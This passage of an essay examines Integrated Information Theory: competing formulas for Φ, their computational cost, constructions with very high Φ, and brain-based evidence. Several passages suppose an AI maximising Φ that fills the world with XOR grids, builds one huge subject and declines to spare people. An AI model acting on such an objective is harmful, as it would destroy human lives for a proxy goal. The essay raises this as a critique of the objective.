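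It is harder to show that the formula for Φ is the right one than to add a tie-breaking rule. Barrett and Mediano argue that if Φ is a fundamental physical quantity like mass or charge, no other formula should fit the axioms equally well. In 2019 they objected that IIT 3.0 relied on a distance measure between probability distributions that had many equally good alternatives. IIT 4.0 dropped that measure, and Albantakis and colleagues say its replacement is the only measure of information consistent with their postulates.

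That claim leaves open how to measure integration. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, keeps IIT 4.0's measure of information but replaces its test for integration with one that counts only synergy, the information that several sources provide jointly and none provides alone. The table shows the results for four pairs of units, where AND means "on if both units were on", OR means "on if at least one was" and XOR means "on if exactly one was". Each figure covers only the cause side of the calculation and is averaged over all the states of the pair.

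| Rules followed by the two units | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | Griffith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One AND, one copies the other | 1.19 | 2.21 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| One AND, one OR | 0.88 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both XOR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The 2008, 2014 and 2023 formulas each put the four pairs in a different order. The 2023 rules rank the mutual pair first and the AND–OR pair last, while Griffith's rules rank the AND–OR pair first and give the mutual pair zero. Griffith argues that zero is correct for the mutual pair because its information does not come together anywhere. Griffith would not regard a brain made of two identical hemispheres that merely copied their states back and forth as having a single experience. Someone who thinks that dependence between the parts is enough for unity will prefer the IIT score.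 The axiom that experience is unified does not seem to decide between these two views.

### Whether a program could find Φ in principle

Once the units, states, time step and formula are fixed, Φ is computable for a finite network, because a program can go through all of the network's finitely many subsets and partitions and calculate Φ to any desired precision. If the program also has to search infinitely many descriptions of the same matter, checking them one at a time will never end, and no good shortcut exists. Barrett and Mediano allow that a physical system might in some sense have a maximum Φ whether or not any observer can find it, which may be enough for a theory of consciousness but not for an AI's objective.

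Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Is Consciousness Computable?*, appear to contradict the claim that Φ is computable. They observe that an XOR unit destroys information by combining two bits into one. Memories would gradually decay if the brain worked like this, so they propose that consciousness integrates information without losing any. Their model is a compressed file. Changing the first word of an uncompressed page is easy, but in a well-compressed version every bit depends on every other, so the first word has no separate location.

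They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. They call a function "integrating" if it loses no information and if knowing its output for one string is essentially no help in describing its output for a very similar string. They prove that no computable function has this property. If one did, a short program could take its output for a random string, try every possible input until one gave that output, flip that input's first bit, and apply the function again. This would produce the output for a very similar string, so the first output would be a great help in describing the second, which contradicts the definition. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but that doesn't affect the proof, because Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length.

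The proof by Maguire and colleagues does not make Φ uncomputable. It is about whether a computer could carry out a certain kind of integration, whereas an AI maximising Φ would need to measure integration. It also defines integration differently from IIT, whose formula works on a finite table of probabilities and does not involve Kolmogorov complexity. The mutual pair, for example, loses no information and is easy to simulate, yet its φs is well above zero under the 2023 rules.

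### How long the calculation takes

There are 2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1 ways to divide n units into two parts, which is 511 for ten units and about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> for a hundred. With the extra parts and one-way cuts that IIT 4.0 allows, ten units have up to about 49 million partitions. Griffith says the search through partitions grows as n!, the product of all the whole numbers up to n. A program has to repeat this search for each of the 1,023 subsets of ten units before it can start on distinctions and relations.

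The software by Mayner and colleagues follows IIT 3.0, and its running time grows roughly as n × 53<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of units. They timed it on 32 processor cores, using rings of units that each take the majority state of their inputs. Three units took about 1 second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. By the formula, eight units would take about 60 times as long as seven, or roughly a week. The practical limit is 10 to 12 units, but the time depends heavily on the wiring, because missing connections let the program skip many cases.

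The software offers two shortcuts. The first considers only partitions that separate a single unit from the rest, which reduced the computation time for a seven-unit system to 0.63 hours. Because it may miss the weakest partition, its result can be too high but never too low. The second ignores any new structure that a partition creates. It is often accurate, but its error has no known bound in either direction.

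A cleverer algorithm might do much better, but there may be a limit to how much. Aaronson conjectured that even approximating Φ is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. He expected this to hold even if each unit has only a few inputs. No fast method is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since, and a proof would not automatically cover IIT 4.0, because the conjecture concerned the 2008 formula.

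This kind of hardness also concerns the worst cases. An AI that wanted a lot of Φ could avoid evaluating arbitrary systems by building regular structures whose scores can be calculated with a simple formula, as φs can for Tanabe's rings. It would then have a reason to prefer simple, repetitive hardware over brains, whose scores it could not compute.

### Faster searches

Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) achieved the most impressive speed-up, in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*. They used an existing algorithm for functions with diminishing returns, meaning that adding a unit to a small set raises the function at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For such functions, the algorithm always finds the best two-way split, and the number of evaluations grows only with the cube of the number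 of units. A simple measure of integration based on mutual information has diminishing returns, but two more refined measures do not, so Kitazono and colleagues tested whether the algorithm still worked for those two.

The search method nearly always found the weakest split. In random 14-unit networks, where every split could be checked, it found the weakest one every time for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it did so every time in one type of network and about 97% of the time in another. When it failed, the score was close to correct but the split was very different, separating one unit from the rest when the true weak point ran through the middle. The method also agreed with a slower search on 50-unit simulations and on recordings from 64 channels on the surface of a monkey's brain. Extrapolation from smaller networks suggests that 100 units would take 197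 seconds with stochastic interaction, against about 10<sup>25</sup> seconds for an exhaustive search.

The method does not meet several of IIT's requirements. It uses statistics from watching a system run, whereas IIT puts the system into every possible state. It considers only two-part splits, although Marshall and colleagues explain that a split into more parts can be the weakest after adjusting for how much it could have cut. Each additional part also makes the fast algorithm much slower. Adjusting for the sizes of the parts, as the 2008 rules did, removes the diminishing-returns property even from the simple measure, and IIT 4.0 makes its own adjustment. The simulations and the analyses of the brain recordings also relied on the assumption that the signals have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

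Most importantly for an AI that has to identify subjects, the method does not find the complex. Someone must choose the set of units in advance, and the algorithm then finds where that set is weakest. Kitazono and colleagues could not express the search for the complex in a form the algorithm can handle.

Other researchers have changed the quantity itself to make it easier to estimate. *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019) replaces exhaustive comparisons of probability distributions with a guided search based on algorithmic complexity. It explicitly sets aside the question of whether the result has anything to do with consciousness.

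### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues object to describing the measures applied to brain recordings as approximations to Φ, as researchers often do. One quantity approximates another only if both have definite values and there is a known bound on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how much it differs from Einstein's more accurate theory. A country's gross domestic product is instead a proxy for its standard of living, because it gives economists some information but no formula connects the two, so no one can bound the error.

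If Φ has no definite value for a brain, no other measure can approximate it. Barrett and colleagues say that the measures used on brain data typically capture at most two of the six properties that IIT requires. This includes the most successful measure, the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. A proxy can still be useful to a doctor, who can check it against patients known to be awake or unconscious, but an AI could not check it this way when comparing arrangements of matter that have never existed.

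Different proxies for Φ can give conflicting results. In a 2019 comparison cited by Barrett and colleagues, Mediano, Seth and Barrett calculated several of them on simple simulated systems. The proxies' behaviour varied substantially, and the same change to a system often raised some and lowered others. Conflict over the direction of a change is worse for an AI optimising a proxy than conflict over the size of a score, because the AI chooses between actions by whether they raise or lower the score.

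An engineer who wanted to give an AI Φ as its objective would therefore have to choose a substitute. Tegmark counted 420 candidates, which combine five ways of splitting the system's dynamics, twelve choices of which probability distributions to compare, and seven ways of comparing them. He cut these to a handful by requiring properties he found attractive, such as never being negative. But people disagree about which properties are attractive. Tegmark listed scoring zero on every deterministic system as a drawback, while the 2025 revision of φs is designed to score zero on them. The AI would pursue whichever measure the engineer had picked. A second AI with a different measure might try to undo the first one's work on the same system, even though both designers believed their AI was increasing integrated information.

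## Which systems score highest on integrated information

Critics and supporters of IIT have been finding simple systems with a high Φ since 2014, mostly to argue about whether the theory is true. An AI that maximised Φ could build the same systems. Many use a single type of component, the XOR gate, which turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on.

### Aaronson's matrix

In 2014 Tegmark challenged Aaronson to back up his doubts about IIT with a calculation. Aaronson responded with a system that does almost nothing and has an enormous Φ. He used an older formula that is simpler than the one in IIT 4.0. Take n units, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and divide them into two groups, A and B. Keep B's current values, set A's values at random and run the system for one step. The effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B), is the entropy of B's new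 values, meaning how many bits it takes on average to record them. Then

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The weakest division is the one with the lowest Φ(A, B) per unit in the smaller group, and Φ is the value of Φ(A, B) at that division.

A high score requires every group of units to depend heavily on every other. Aaronson achieved this with a Vandermonde matrix, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is i<sup>j−1</sup>. Each unit's new value is the remainder after dividing a weighted sum of all the old values by p, with the weights taken from that unit's row. If p is large enough, every way of splitting the system ties for weakest, the tie that left Φ undefined under the old rules. Aaronson broke the tie by keeping only the first n/2 rows and using each twice, with n a multiple of 4. The units then form pairs whose two members always take the same new value.

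The weakest division now puts half of the units on each side and keeps every pair together. B has n/2 units but only n/4 different new values. A's random values are enough to make those n/4 values independent and completely random, so EI(A→B) is (n/4) log₂ p. The same holds in the other direction, which gives

Φ = (n/4) log₂ p + (n/4) log₂ p = (n/2) log₂ p

This division scores log₂ p per unit in the smaller group. Splitting pairs raises the score because it gives each side more distinct values. Unequal groups also raise the score. If the smaller group contains a fraction c of the units, the score per unit is at least (½ + min(1, 1/(2c) − ½)) log₂ p, which equals log₂ p when c is ½ and exceeds it when c is smaller.

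With n = 4 and p = 11, the rules are

- units 1 and 2 both become x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- units 3 and 4 both become x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are the old values and only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. Put units 1 and 2 in A and units 3 and 4 in B. If x₁ and x₂ are random, units 3 and 4 are equally likely to take any of 11 values, but they always take the same one, so EI(A→B) is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. EI(B→A) is also 3.46 bits, and Φ is about 6.9 bits. That is 3.46 bits per unit in the smaller group, while each of the other six divisions has 6.92. The whole system can hold only 13.8 bits, so half of its information counts as integrated.

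Aaronson called the repeated rows an "ironic little hack". They reduce mixing in the system but also change which division counts as the weakest, which guarantees a large Φ. An AI maximising this formula would have the same reason to weaken a system in one place.

The original matrix turns the coefficients of a polynomial into the polynomial's values at n points. Engineers use the same operation in Reed–Solomon codes, which let a DVD player correct errors caused by scratches. Aaronson pointed out that with n around 10<sup>14</sup>, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. The formula gives over 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The old Φ can't exceed the total information in a system, so a brain modelled as 85 billion on/off neurons could have a Φ of at most 85 billion bits. A more detailed model of each neuron would raise that limit.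 The system can also feed its outputs back in as the next inputs, which answers the objection that the matrix only turns inputs into outputs.

### Expander graphs

A physical machine could not easily give each unit 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. Real circuits consist of gates with a few wires each, and the Φ of the gates might be much lower than the Φ of the abstract matrix. Aaronson thought this was a good objection, but he thought sparse networks could avoid it. Low-density parity-check codes, another kind of error-correcting code, spread information widely even though each check combines only a few bits.

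An expander graph is a network with few connections per node in which every set of nodes that is not too large has many neighbours outside it. Aaronson's version has two columns of n nodes. Any k nodes on the left are wired to at least (1 + ε)k nodes on the right, or to all n if (1 + ε)k is more than n, where ε is a fixed positive number. Three wires per node are enough, and wiring the nodes at random usually works. Separating a large group of nodes from the rest then requires cutting many wires.

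Flipping any one input of an XOR gate always flips its output, so cutting any input wire and replacing its signal with noise makes the output completely random. An AND gate with one input off stays off whatever the other input is, so cutting the other wire may change nothing.

Aaronson did not calculate Φ for a particular sparse network, but he felt safe in asserting that someone could build one with a provably large Φ, though they would have to "muck around a bit". One of his readers objected that a large expander would not leave enough room for its wires. Aaronson answered that brains have the same problem, which is why the white matter in the middle of a brain is mostly wiring between parts of the grey matter near the surface. A geometric limit on Φ would therefore apply to brains as well as expanders.

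### Tononi's reply

Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi sent him a 14-page reply accepting his main point, that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious. Tononi added that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. In Aaronson's terms, a grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, because cutting it in half means cutting about √n wires. A million gates in a grid would score around 1,000, while the same number in a line would score next to nothing, because cutting one wire in the middle separates the halves.

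Tononi's argument for the conscious grid starts from what it is like to look at a blank wall. The experience contains a great many places, even though it seems empty. Each place is above, below, left or right of others, and nearer to some than to others. We are aware of all this at once, without working it out. According to IIT, something physical must specify these relationships, and a grid of connected units can do it whether the units are on or off. Tononi therefore thinks such a grid has its own experience of space.

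Aaronson's quick answer was that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. This is a little unfair, because Tononi's claim concerns a grid inside the brain of the person looking at the wall. Aaronson's other answer is stronger. A rope also looks structured, with points to the left and right of each other and points in between, yet IIT denies that a line of XOR gates has any significant experience. Barrett and colleagues describe later work in which supporters of IIT link the feeling of flowing time to a chain of units connected in one direction. But even if our experience of space depends on a grid in the brain, a grid on its own may not have experiences, because the rest of the brain may be necessary too.

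They also disagreed about how to test a theory of consciousness. Tononi compared Aaronson's appeal to common sense with the old certainty that the Sun goes around the Earth. Aaronson replied that people need some clear cases to know what a word means. If a new thermometer gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, the thermometer is wrong, because "hot" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thought it equally clear that awake people are conscious and that walls and Reed–Solomon codes are not, and he was more confident that his toaster isn't conscious than in any of IIT's postulates.

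Tononi's main evidence was the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Surgeons can remove it with little effect on the patient's consciousness, and IIT explains this by the lack of sideways connections between the cerebellum's modules. Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum does not have its own separate consciousness. If we can use common sense to rule that out in support of IIT, we should also be able to use it to reject IIT's claim that the grid is conscious.

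Tononi can avoid the inconsistency by drawing a narrower conclusion from the cerebellum. People without one can report that they are still conscious, which is evidence that *their* consciousness does not depend on it. No comparable evidence exists about the grid. But then the cerebellum evidence supports only the claim that human consciousness needs a certain kind of wiring, and someone can accept that while denying that the wiring is sufficient.

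Tononi and Aaronson agree about which systems have a high Φ, and this matters when choosing an AI's goal. An AI that filled the world with XOR grids would create nothing of value if Aaronson is right, and experiences of empty space if Tononi is right. Few people would choose those experiences over the lives they replaced.

### Computer searches

Researchers have also searched for high-Φ networks by computer, but only among very small ones. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) reports the IIT 3.0 scores of every type of network made of three, four or five AND, OR and XOR gates. A network's Φ, averaged over all its states, rose with its number of high-entropy gates, meaning those whose outputs are hardest to predict. XOR has the highest entropy of the three gate types. The pattern did not hold when the networks were compared in a single state.

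Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm*, generated tables of transition probabilities at random and scored them, also under IIT 3.0. Their program gradually generated more networks of the sizes that had scored best. It did not improve good networks step by step, because changing a single entry in the table can make the table invalid and leave Φ undefined. In a search over networks of two to five units, its best score was 3.17, compared with 2.08 for an ordinary random search. Networks of six or more units took too long to evaluate.

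Typical networks scored much lower. The average Φ was 0.05 for three units and 0.17 for four in samples of 100, and 0.33 for five in a separate sample. The best network found had about ten times the Φ of an average five-unit network. The searches were short, so better networks of the same size may well exist.

An AI would have to build special hardware to get a high score, because it could not get one just by running the right software on an ordinary computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a small network with a Φ of 391.25 ibits and a 117-unit computer that simulates the network's output exactly but has a Φ of less than 6 ibits.

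### How large Φ can get

*Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2023) derives limits on Φ under IIT 4.0. Cutting one connection between on/off units can at most halve the probability of a unit's state, a loss of at most 1 ibit. The value of a distinction in ibits therefore can't exceed the number of possible connections between the units that make it and the units it is about. In a system of N units, that number is at most N². The values of all possible distinctions sum to at most (N²/2) × 2<sup>N</sup>.

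Relations raise the limit much further. A relation can add no more to Φ than the weakest distinction in it, but there can be so many relations that the limit on Φ grows as N² × 2<sup>(2<sup>N</sup>)</sup>. For 20 units, this is a number with more than 315,000 digits.

No network with more than one unit can reach the limit. If a set of units makes the strongest possible distinction about some target, no larger set containing it and no smaller set within it can do the same for an overlapping target. For example, in the separate pair from earlier, where each unit copies itself, each unit specifies itself perfectly, so the two have nothing left to specify jointly.

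Zaeemzadeh and Tononi concluded that densely connected grids are the best candidates for high integrated information. Because the weakest distinction limits a relation, making a few distinctions very strong adds little. Integrated information is highest when distinctions about equally many units have equal strength. Repetitive networks can satisfy this condition, unlike randomly wired ones. It also helps if each distinction is about many units, because more distinctions then overlap. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that a region towards the back of the cerebral cortex is built as a densely connected grid.

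They designed networks that came close to a tighter limit they had calculated numerically, but each design was optimal in only one state. They also did not check whether their networks were complexes. A network that is not a complex would not count toward the goal of an AI following the theory.

### Mayeux's ring

In October 2026, *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) supplied the missing check for one family of networks. Each network is a ring of N on/off units, where N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3. Each unit's next state is the XOR of its own state and the states of the next two units clockwise. Mayeux proved that every such ring is a complex and that its Φ grows extremely fast with N. Language models wrote most of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and people chose the statements to prove.

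The condition that N is not a multiple of 3 keeps the ring reversible, meaning that every state has exactly one possible past. If N is a multiple of 3, the repeating pattern on-on-off turns every unit off at the next step, because every three consecutive units include exactly two that are on. A ring that is all off stays off, so two different pasts lead to the same present, and the present gives less information about the past.

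The ring is a complex if its φs is higher than that of any of its parts. If a partition cuts any of a unit's inputs, the unit becomes equally likely to be on or off, a loss of 1 ibit. The partition's total loss in ibits is therefore the number of units that lose an input. As before, the partition with the smallest loss per possible connection cut sets φs. The table compares the options for a ring of 20 units.

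| Units that lose an input | Most possible connections cut | Loss per possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.023 |
| 4 (ring cut into arcs of 6, 7 and 7) | 224 | 0.018 |

Each of the first three rows gives the best possible figure for its kind of partition, and the figure in the last row is better than all three. The selected partition must therefore affect at least four units, and φs is at least 4.

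Every part of the ring has a φs below 4. A part is missing at least one unit, which leaves a gap. The part can be split in half by cutting the inputs that the units just before the gap, going clockwise, get from the other half. At most one unit loses an input, because the rest of the units before the gap get theirs from each other or from the missing unit. This limits φs to 4m/(m + 1) for a part with m units, or 3.8 for 19 units of a 20-unit ring.

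Mayeux proved this for every state of the ring, but assumed that nothing exists outside it. A real ring would have a power supply and other surroundings, so someone would have to check that no larger system including the ring has a higher φs.

### One ring of 40 or two rings of 20

The proof that Φ is large counts arcs, meaning runs of neighbouring units. When all the units are on, every arc of three or more units makes a distinction, and the arc's own units are among those the distinction is about. Any collection of arcs through the same unit therefore overlaps there and forms a relation. In a ring of 20, Mayeux counts 81 arcs through a given unit, which gives about 2<sup>81</sup> relations. Each is worth at least 2<sup>−20</sup>/40 ibits. To get a simple formula, Mayeux replaces the 81 with N²/8, which is 50, and obtains

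Φ ≥ 2<sup>⌊N²/8⌋</sup> × 2<sup>−N</sup> / (2N) − 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound says nothing useful for rings of up to 11 units, but it is above 2.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> ibits at 20 units and about 1.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> at 40.

The true values are probably much higher. Mayeux estimates that about N²/2 distinctions share each unit and that each relation contributes at least about 1/(2N) ibits, which gives roughly 2<sup>N²/2</sup>/(2N).

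| | Ring of 20 | Ring of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved lower bound | 2.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| Sharper estimate of the lower bound | 4 × 10<sup>58</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>238</sup> |

The estimate implies that joining two rings of 20 units into one ring of 40 greatly increases their total Φ. Showing this requires an upper bound for the smaller rings, because their Φ might be far above its lower bound. Mayeux also found that arcs of three or more units and the whole ring seem to be the only distinctions. If so, a ring of 20 has 341 distinctions and fewer than 2<sup>341</sup> relations. By Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's limit, no distinction or relation contributes more than 400 ibits, so two such rings have less than 10<sup>106</sup> ibits in total. The single ring of 40 has more than 10<sup>238</sup> if the estimate is right.

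The Lean proof covers the first row of the table and the claims that the ring is a complex and that arcs make distinctions. It does not cover the sharper estimate or the claim that there are no other distinctions. Mayeux checked that last claim exhaustively for rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units and sketched an argument for the general case. The comparison between one ring and two is therefore strongly supported but not yet fully proved.

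If it is correct, the number of subjects would matter little to an AI maximising total Φ over the world. Tegmark's comparison of 10 billion suffering people with 9 billion happy ones depends on each person adding about the same amount. With sums that grow this fast, the largest single complex could outweigh everything else, and the AI would do best to put its material into one huge subject. By contrast, the three-arc partition keeps φs below 8 however large the ring is, so an AI maximising φs would gain almost nothing by making the ring bigger.

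The ring also shows that a one-dimensional arrangement is enough to make the Φ of IIT 4.0 astronomically large. In 2014, Aaronson expected lines to score next to nothing, and a ring is essentially a line with its ends joined. His expectation remains roughly true of φs.

### A ring that does nothing

Mayeux's bound on Φ applies to the state in which every unit is on. The ring stays in that state because each unit's next state is the XOR of three "on" inputs, which is "on".

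The proof uses the 2023 definitions. Under the revised φs of Mayner and colleagues, Mayeux's ring would not be a subject, because it is deterministic. But Tanabe found that a ring of noisy copying units has a positive φs that can approach 1 ibit but never reach it. The ideal reliability of each unit is about 94% for a ring of 10 and approaches 100% as the ring grows. Mayner and colleagues also found that a noisy six-unit network from the 2023 paper remains a complex under the revised φs. A slightly noisy version of Mayeux's ring might therefore keep most of its Φ and count as a subject, but nobody has shown this.

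The Φ of a human brain is unknown, so nobody can say whether the ring would outscore a person. If the back of the cortex is a dense lattice of the kind Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe, its Φ could be far higher than that of a ring with the same number of units. Mayeux originally expected the ring's Φ to grow about as fast as their upper limit, but dropped the idea after realising that the ring has too few distinctions. Some other network's Φ might still grow that fast. This uncertainty gives little reason to expect that an AI maximising Φ would spare people. If dense lattices score best, the AI could build larger and more regular ones than evolution has.

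### Does an unchanging grid have much experience?

Barrett and colleagues think that the grid is less of a problem than Aaronson made it. They accept that an inactive grid has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid gets larger. But they argue that a high Φ at one moment is not the same as a lot of consciousness, and propose describing a conscious system with three quantities:

- the average of Φ over a period of time, as a measure of intensity;
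- how much the system's cause-effect structure, meaning its distinctions and relations, varies over that period;
- how complex that structure is.

An inactive grid has a high average Φ, but its structure is very simple and never changes. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it has at most a minimal experience, of an empty space in which no time passes. The same conclusion applies to Mayeux's ring with every unit on, since nothing in it changes and all arcs of the same length are alike.

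The reply works less well for other systems. Barrett and colleagues use the name "expander grid" for a flat grid in which each gate connects to its nearest neighbours, but Aaronson's expanders are not flat and can have random wiring. Barrett and colleagues say that complexity comes from uneven connections, so a random expander might count as complex.

Starting Mayeux's ring of 20 with one unit on is also enough to keep it changing. The number of units that are on goes from 1 to 3, 3, 5 and 3 over the next four steps, and because the ring is reversible, it can never settle into a fixed state. It is still a complex at every step, although nobody has calculated its Φ in these states or how much Φ varies between them. An AI that needed variation could start with this ring.

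It is also doubtful that variation should count in this way. Someone in severe, unchanging pain for an hour would score zero for variation, but the pain would be no less important for being constant. Barrett and colleagues even say that an inactive grid has an experience when someone first assembles it and none after that. A supporter of IIT could answer that a system that stays in the same state keeps having the same experience.

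Their proposal may still rescue IIT as a theory of consciousness by giving up Φ as the measure of how much consciousness there is. They say it is unclear what aspect of experience Φ captures. An AI with the three quantities as its objective would have a different goal from one that maximised Φ. Its designers would have to decide how much variation is worth a given loss of intensity, and they would need a formula for complexity, which Barrett and colleagues do not provide. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that any set of quantities drawn from the cause-effect structure could capture everything that matters in human consciousness. The capacity for suffering is one example they give of what might be left out.

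## Whether integrated information tracks experience

Nearly all the evidence about integrated information comes from human brains, because people, unlike a ring of XOR gates, can describe what they experience. No one has calculated Φ for a brain, so researchers look for signs of integration in brain activity and compare them with what people say and do.

### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful of these signs is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the proxy for Φ mentioned earlier. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into a small patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. If the cortex works as a single whole with many possible states, the pulse's effects should spread widely and differ from place to place. Barrett and colleagues summarise a series of experiments, beginning in 2005, that fit this prediction. In deep sleep and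 under anaesthesia, the response stays near the stimulated patch and looks much the same at every electrode. In conscious people, it travels further and varies more.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn this difference into a number. The coil delivers a pulse about every two seconds. From the voltages at 60 electrodes, a program estimates where in the cortex currents are flowing, and it discards activity that does not reliably follow the pulse. It records the rest as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse. The program then measures how far the table can be compressed. If only one place responds, or if every place responds alike, the table is repetitive and compresses well. PCI, which is adjusted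 for the overall mix of ones and zeros, is high when the table compresses badly.

Earlier researchers had tested healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, and set a PCI cutoff of 0.31 that separated their conscious from unconscious states without error. PCI was below the cutoff in non-REM sleep and under anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon, and above it in wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. Dreaming and ketamine are the most informative cases because people in those states barely respond to their surroundings but often describe vivid experiences afterwards. Their PCI was in the conscious range despite this lack of response, which matched their later reports.

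Doctors most need such a test for patients whose state is in doubt after a severe brain injury. Minimally conscious patients occasionally do something purposeful, while unresponsive patients show only reflexes. The table shows how many patients scored above the cutoff in a 2016 study of 81 patients and in Sinitsyn and colleagues' attempt to replicate it in Moscow.

| Diagnosis from behaviour | 2016 study | Moscow study |
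|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Unresponsive | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |

The Moscow study also included one patient who had recently emerged from the minimally conscious state and scored above the cutoff. The people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses, so their expectations could not have biased the scores. The team could stimulate only one site in half of the patients, which may have made some scores too low.

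The high scores among unresponsive patients are harder to interpret. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or the scores may be false alarms. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month follow-up information for three of the four high scorers in Moscow. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Three patients are too few to settle the question, and a patient could be conscious throughout without ever recovering the ability to show it. PCI's false-alarm rate is therefore known only for sleep and anaesthesia, where people can wake up and report what they experienced.

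There is also little evidence that a higher PCI means more consciousness. Minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour, such as following commands, did not score significantly higher than those with simpler behaviour. The sample was small, and behaviour may be a poor guide to how much someone experiences. Still, the evidence so far supports PCI only as a test of whether someone is conscious, and an AI maximising consciousness would need to measure how conscious someone is.

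PCI's success supports several theories. Global neuronal workspace theory, IIT's best-known rival, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the head, has a leading role. That theory would also lead one to expect signals in a conscious brain to spread widely and produce varied effects. Barrett and colleagues say that the PCI results equally fit weaker versions of IIT that drop its formula. They add that it is hard to imagine anyone inventing PCI without some version of IIT, which counts in the theory's favour as a source of ideas. PCI's success does not show that exclusion, the counting of relations or the rest of IIT's calculation is correct.

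### The adversarial test of 2025

To choose between theories, researchers need an experiment for which the theories predict different results. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on such an experiment in advance and let other people run it. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports such a collaboration with 256 participants. Researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, the magnetic fields of the brain in 102, and electrical activity in 34 epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls.

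Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for rare targets. Most images were not targets, so the researchers could study what happens when people see something without having to act on it. IIT's supporters expected the conscious part of the brain to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, where the wiring seems well suited to integration. The two camps registered three pairs of predictions.

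| Question | IIT | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex must carry it too | Both regions carried the image's category, but only the back reliably carried its orientation |
| How does it last? | Activity at the back continues as long as the image | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal burst at the end was missing |
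| Which areas work in step? | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the image lasts | Later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither |

The results went against global workspace theory's prediction that prefrontal activity would burst when an image appeared and again when it disappeared. The viewer's experience changes when a blank screen replaces the image, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. The method could detect this pattern, because it found it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

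IIT narrowly passed the test on duration. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 stayed active for as long as the image was there. Only eight of the 53 that responded selectively to faces did so. Face direction was a further problem for IIT, because the recordings showed which way a face was pointing for only the first half second, although the viewer could still see it after that.

IIT failed most clearly on synchrony. Its supporters had predicted that early visual areas and the areas that recognise faces or objects would share a fast rhythm for as long as the image lasted. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony in slower rhythms, and most of it was an ordinary reaction to the image's appearance. Supporters of IIT have pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and have suggested that the relevant rhythm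 may be slower. Both points are reasonable, but the slower rhythm would count in IIT's favour only if someone predicted it in advance and then found it.

None of this tests Φ directly. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, so they tested proposals about how the brain implements it. Deriving the synchrony prediction from IIT requires assuming that the back of the cortex forms the main complex and that causal links between its neurons show up as a shared rhythm. If the prediction fails, IIT's supporters can give up either assumption and keep the formula. The successful predictions about the back of the cortex also add little support to the formula, since several other theories locate visual experience there too. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* interprets the outcome as a problem with the available measurements more than with the two theories.

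### Tests planned since then

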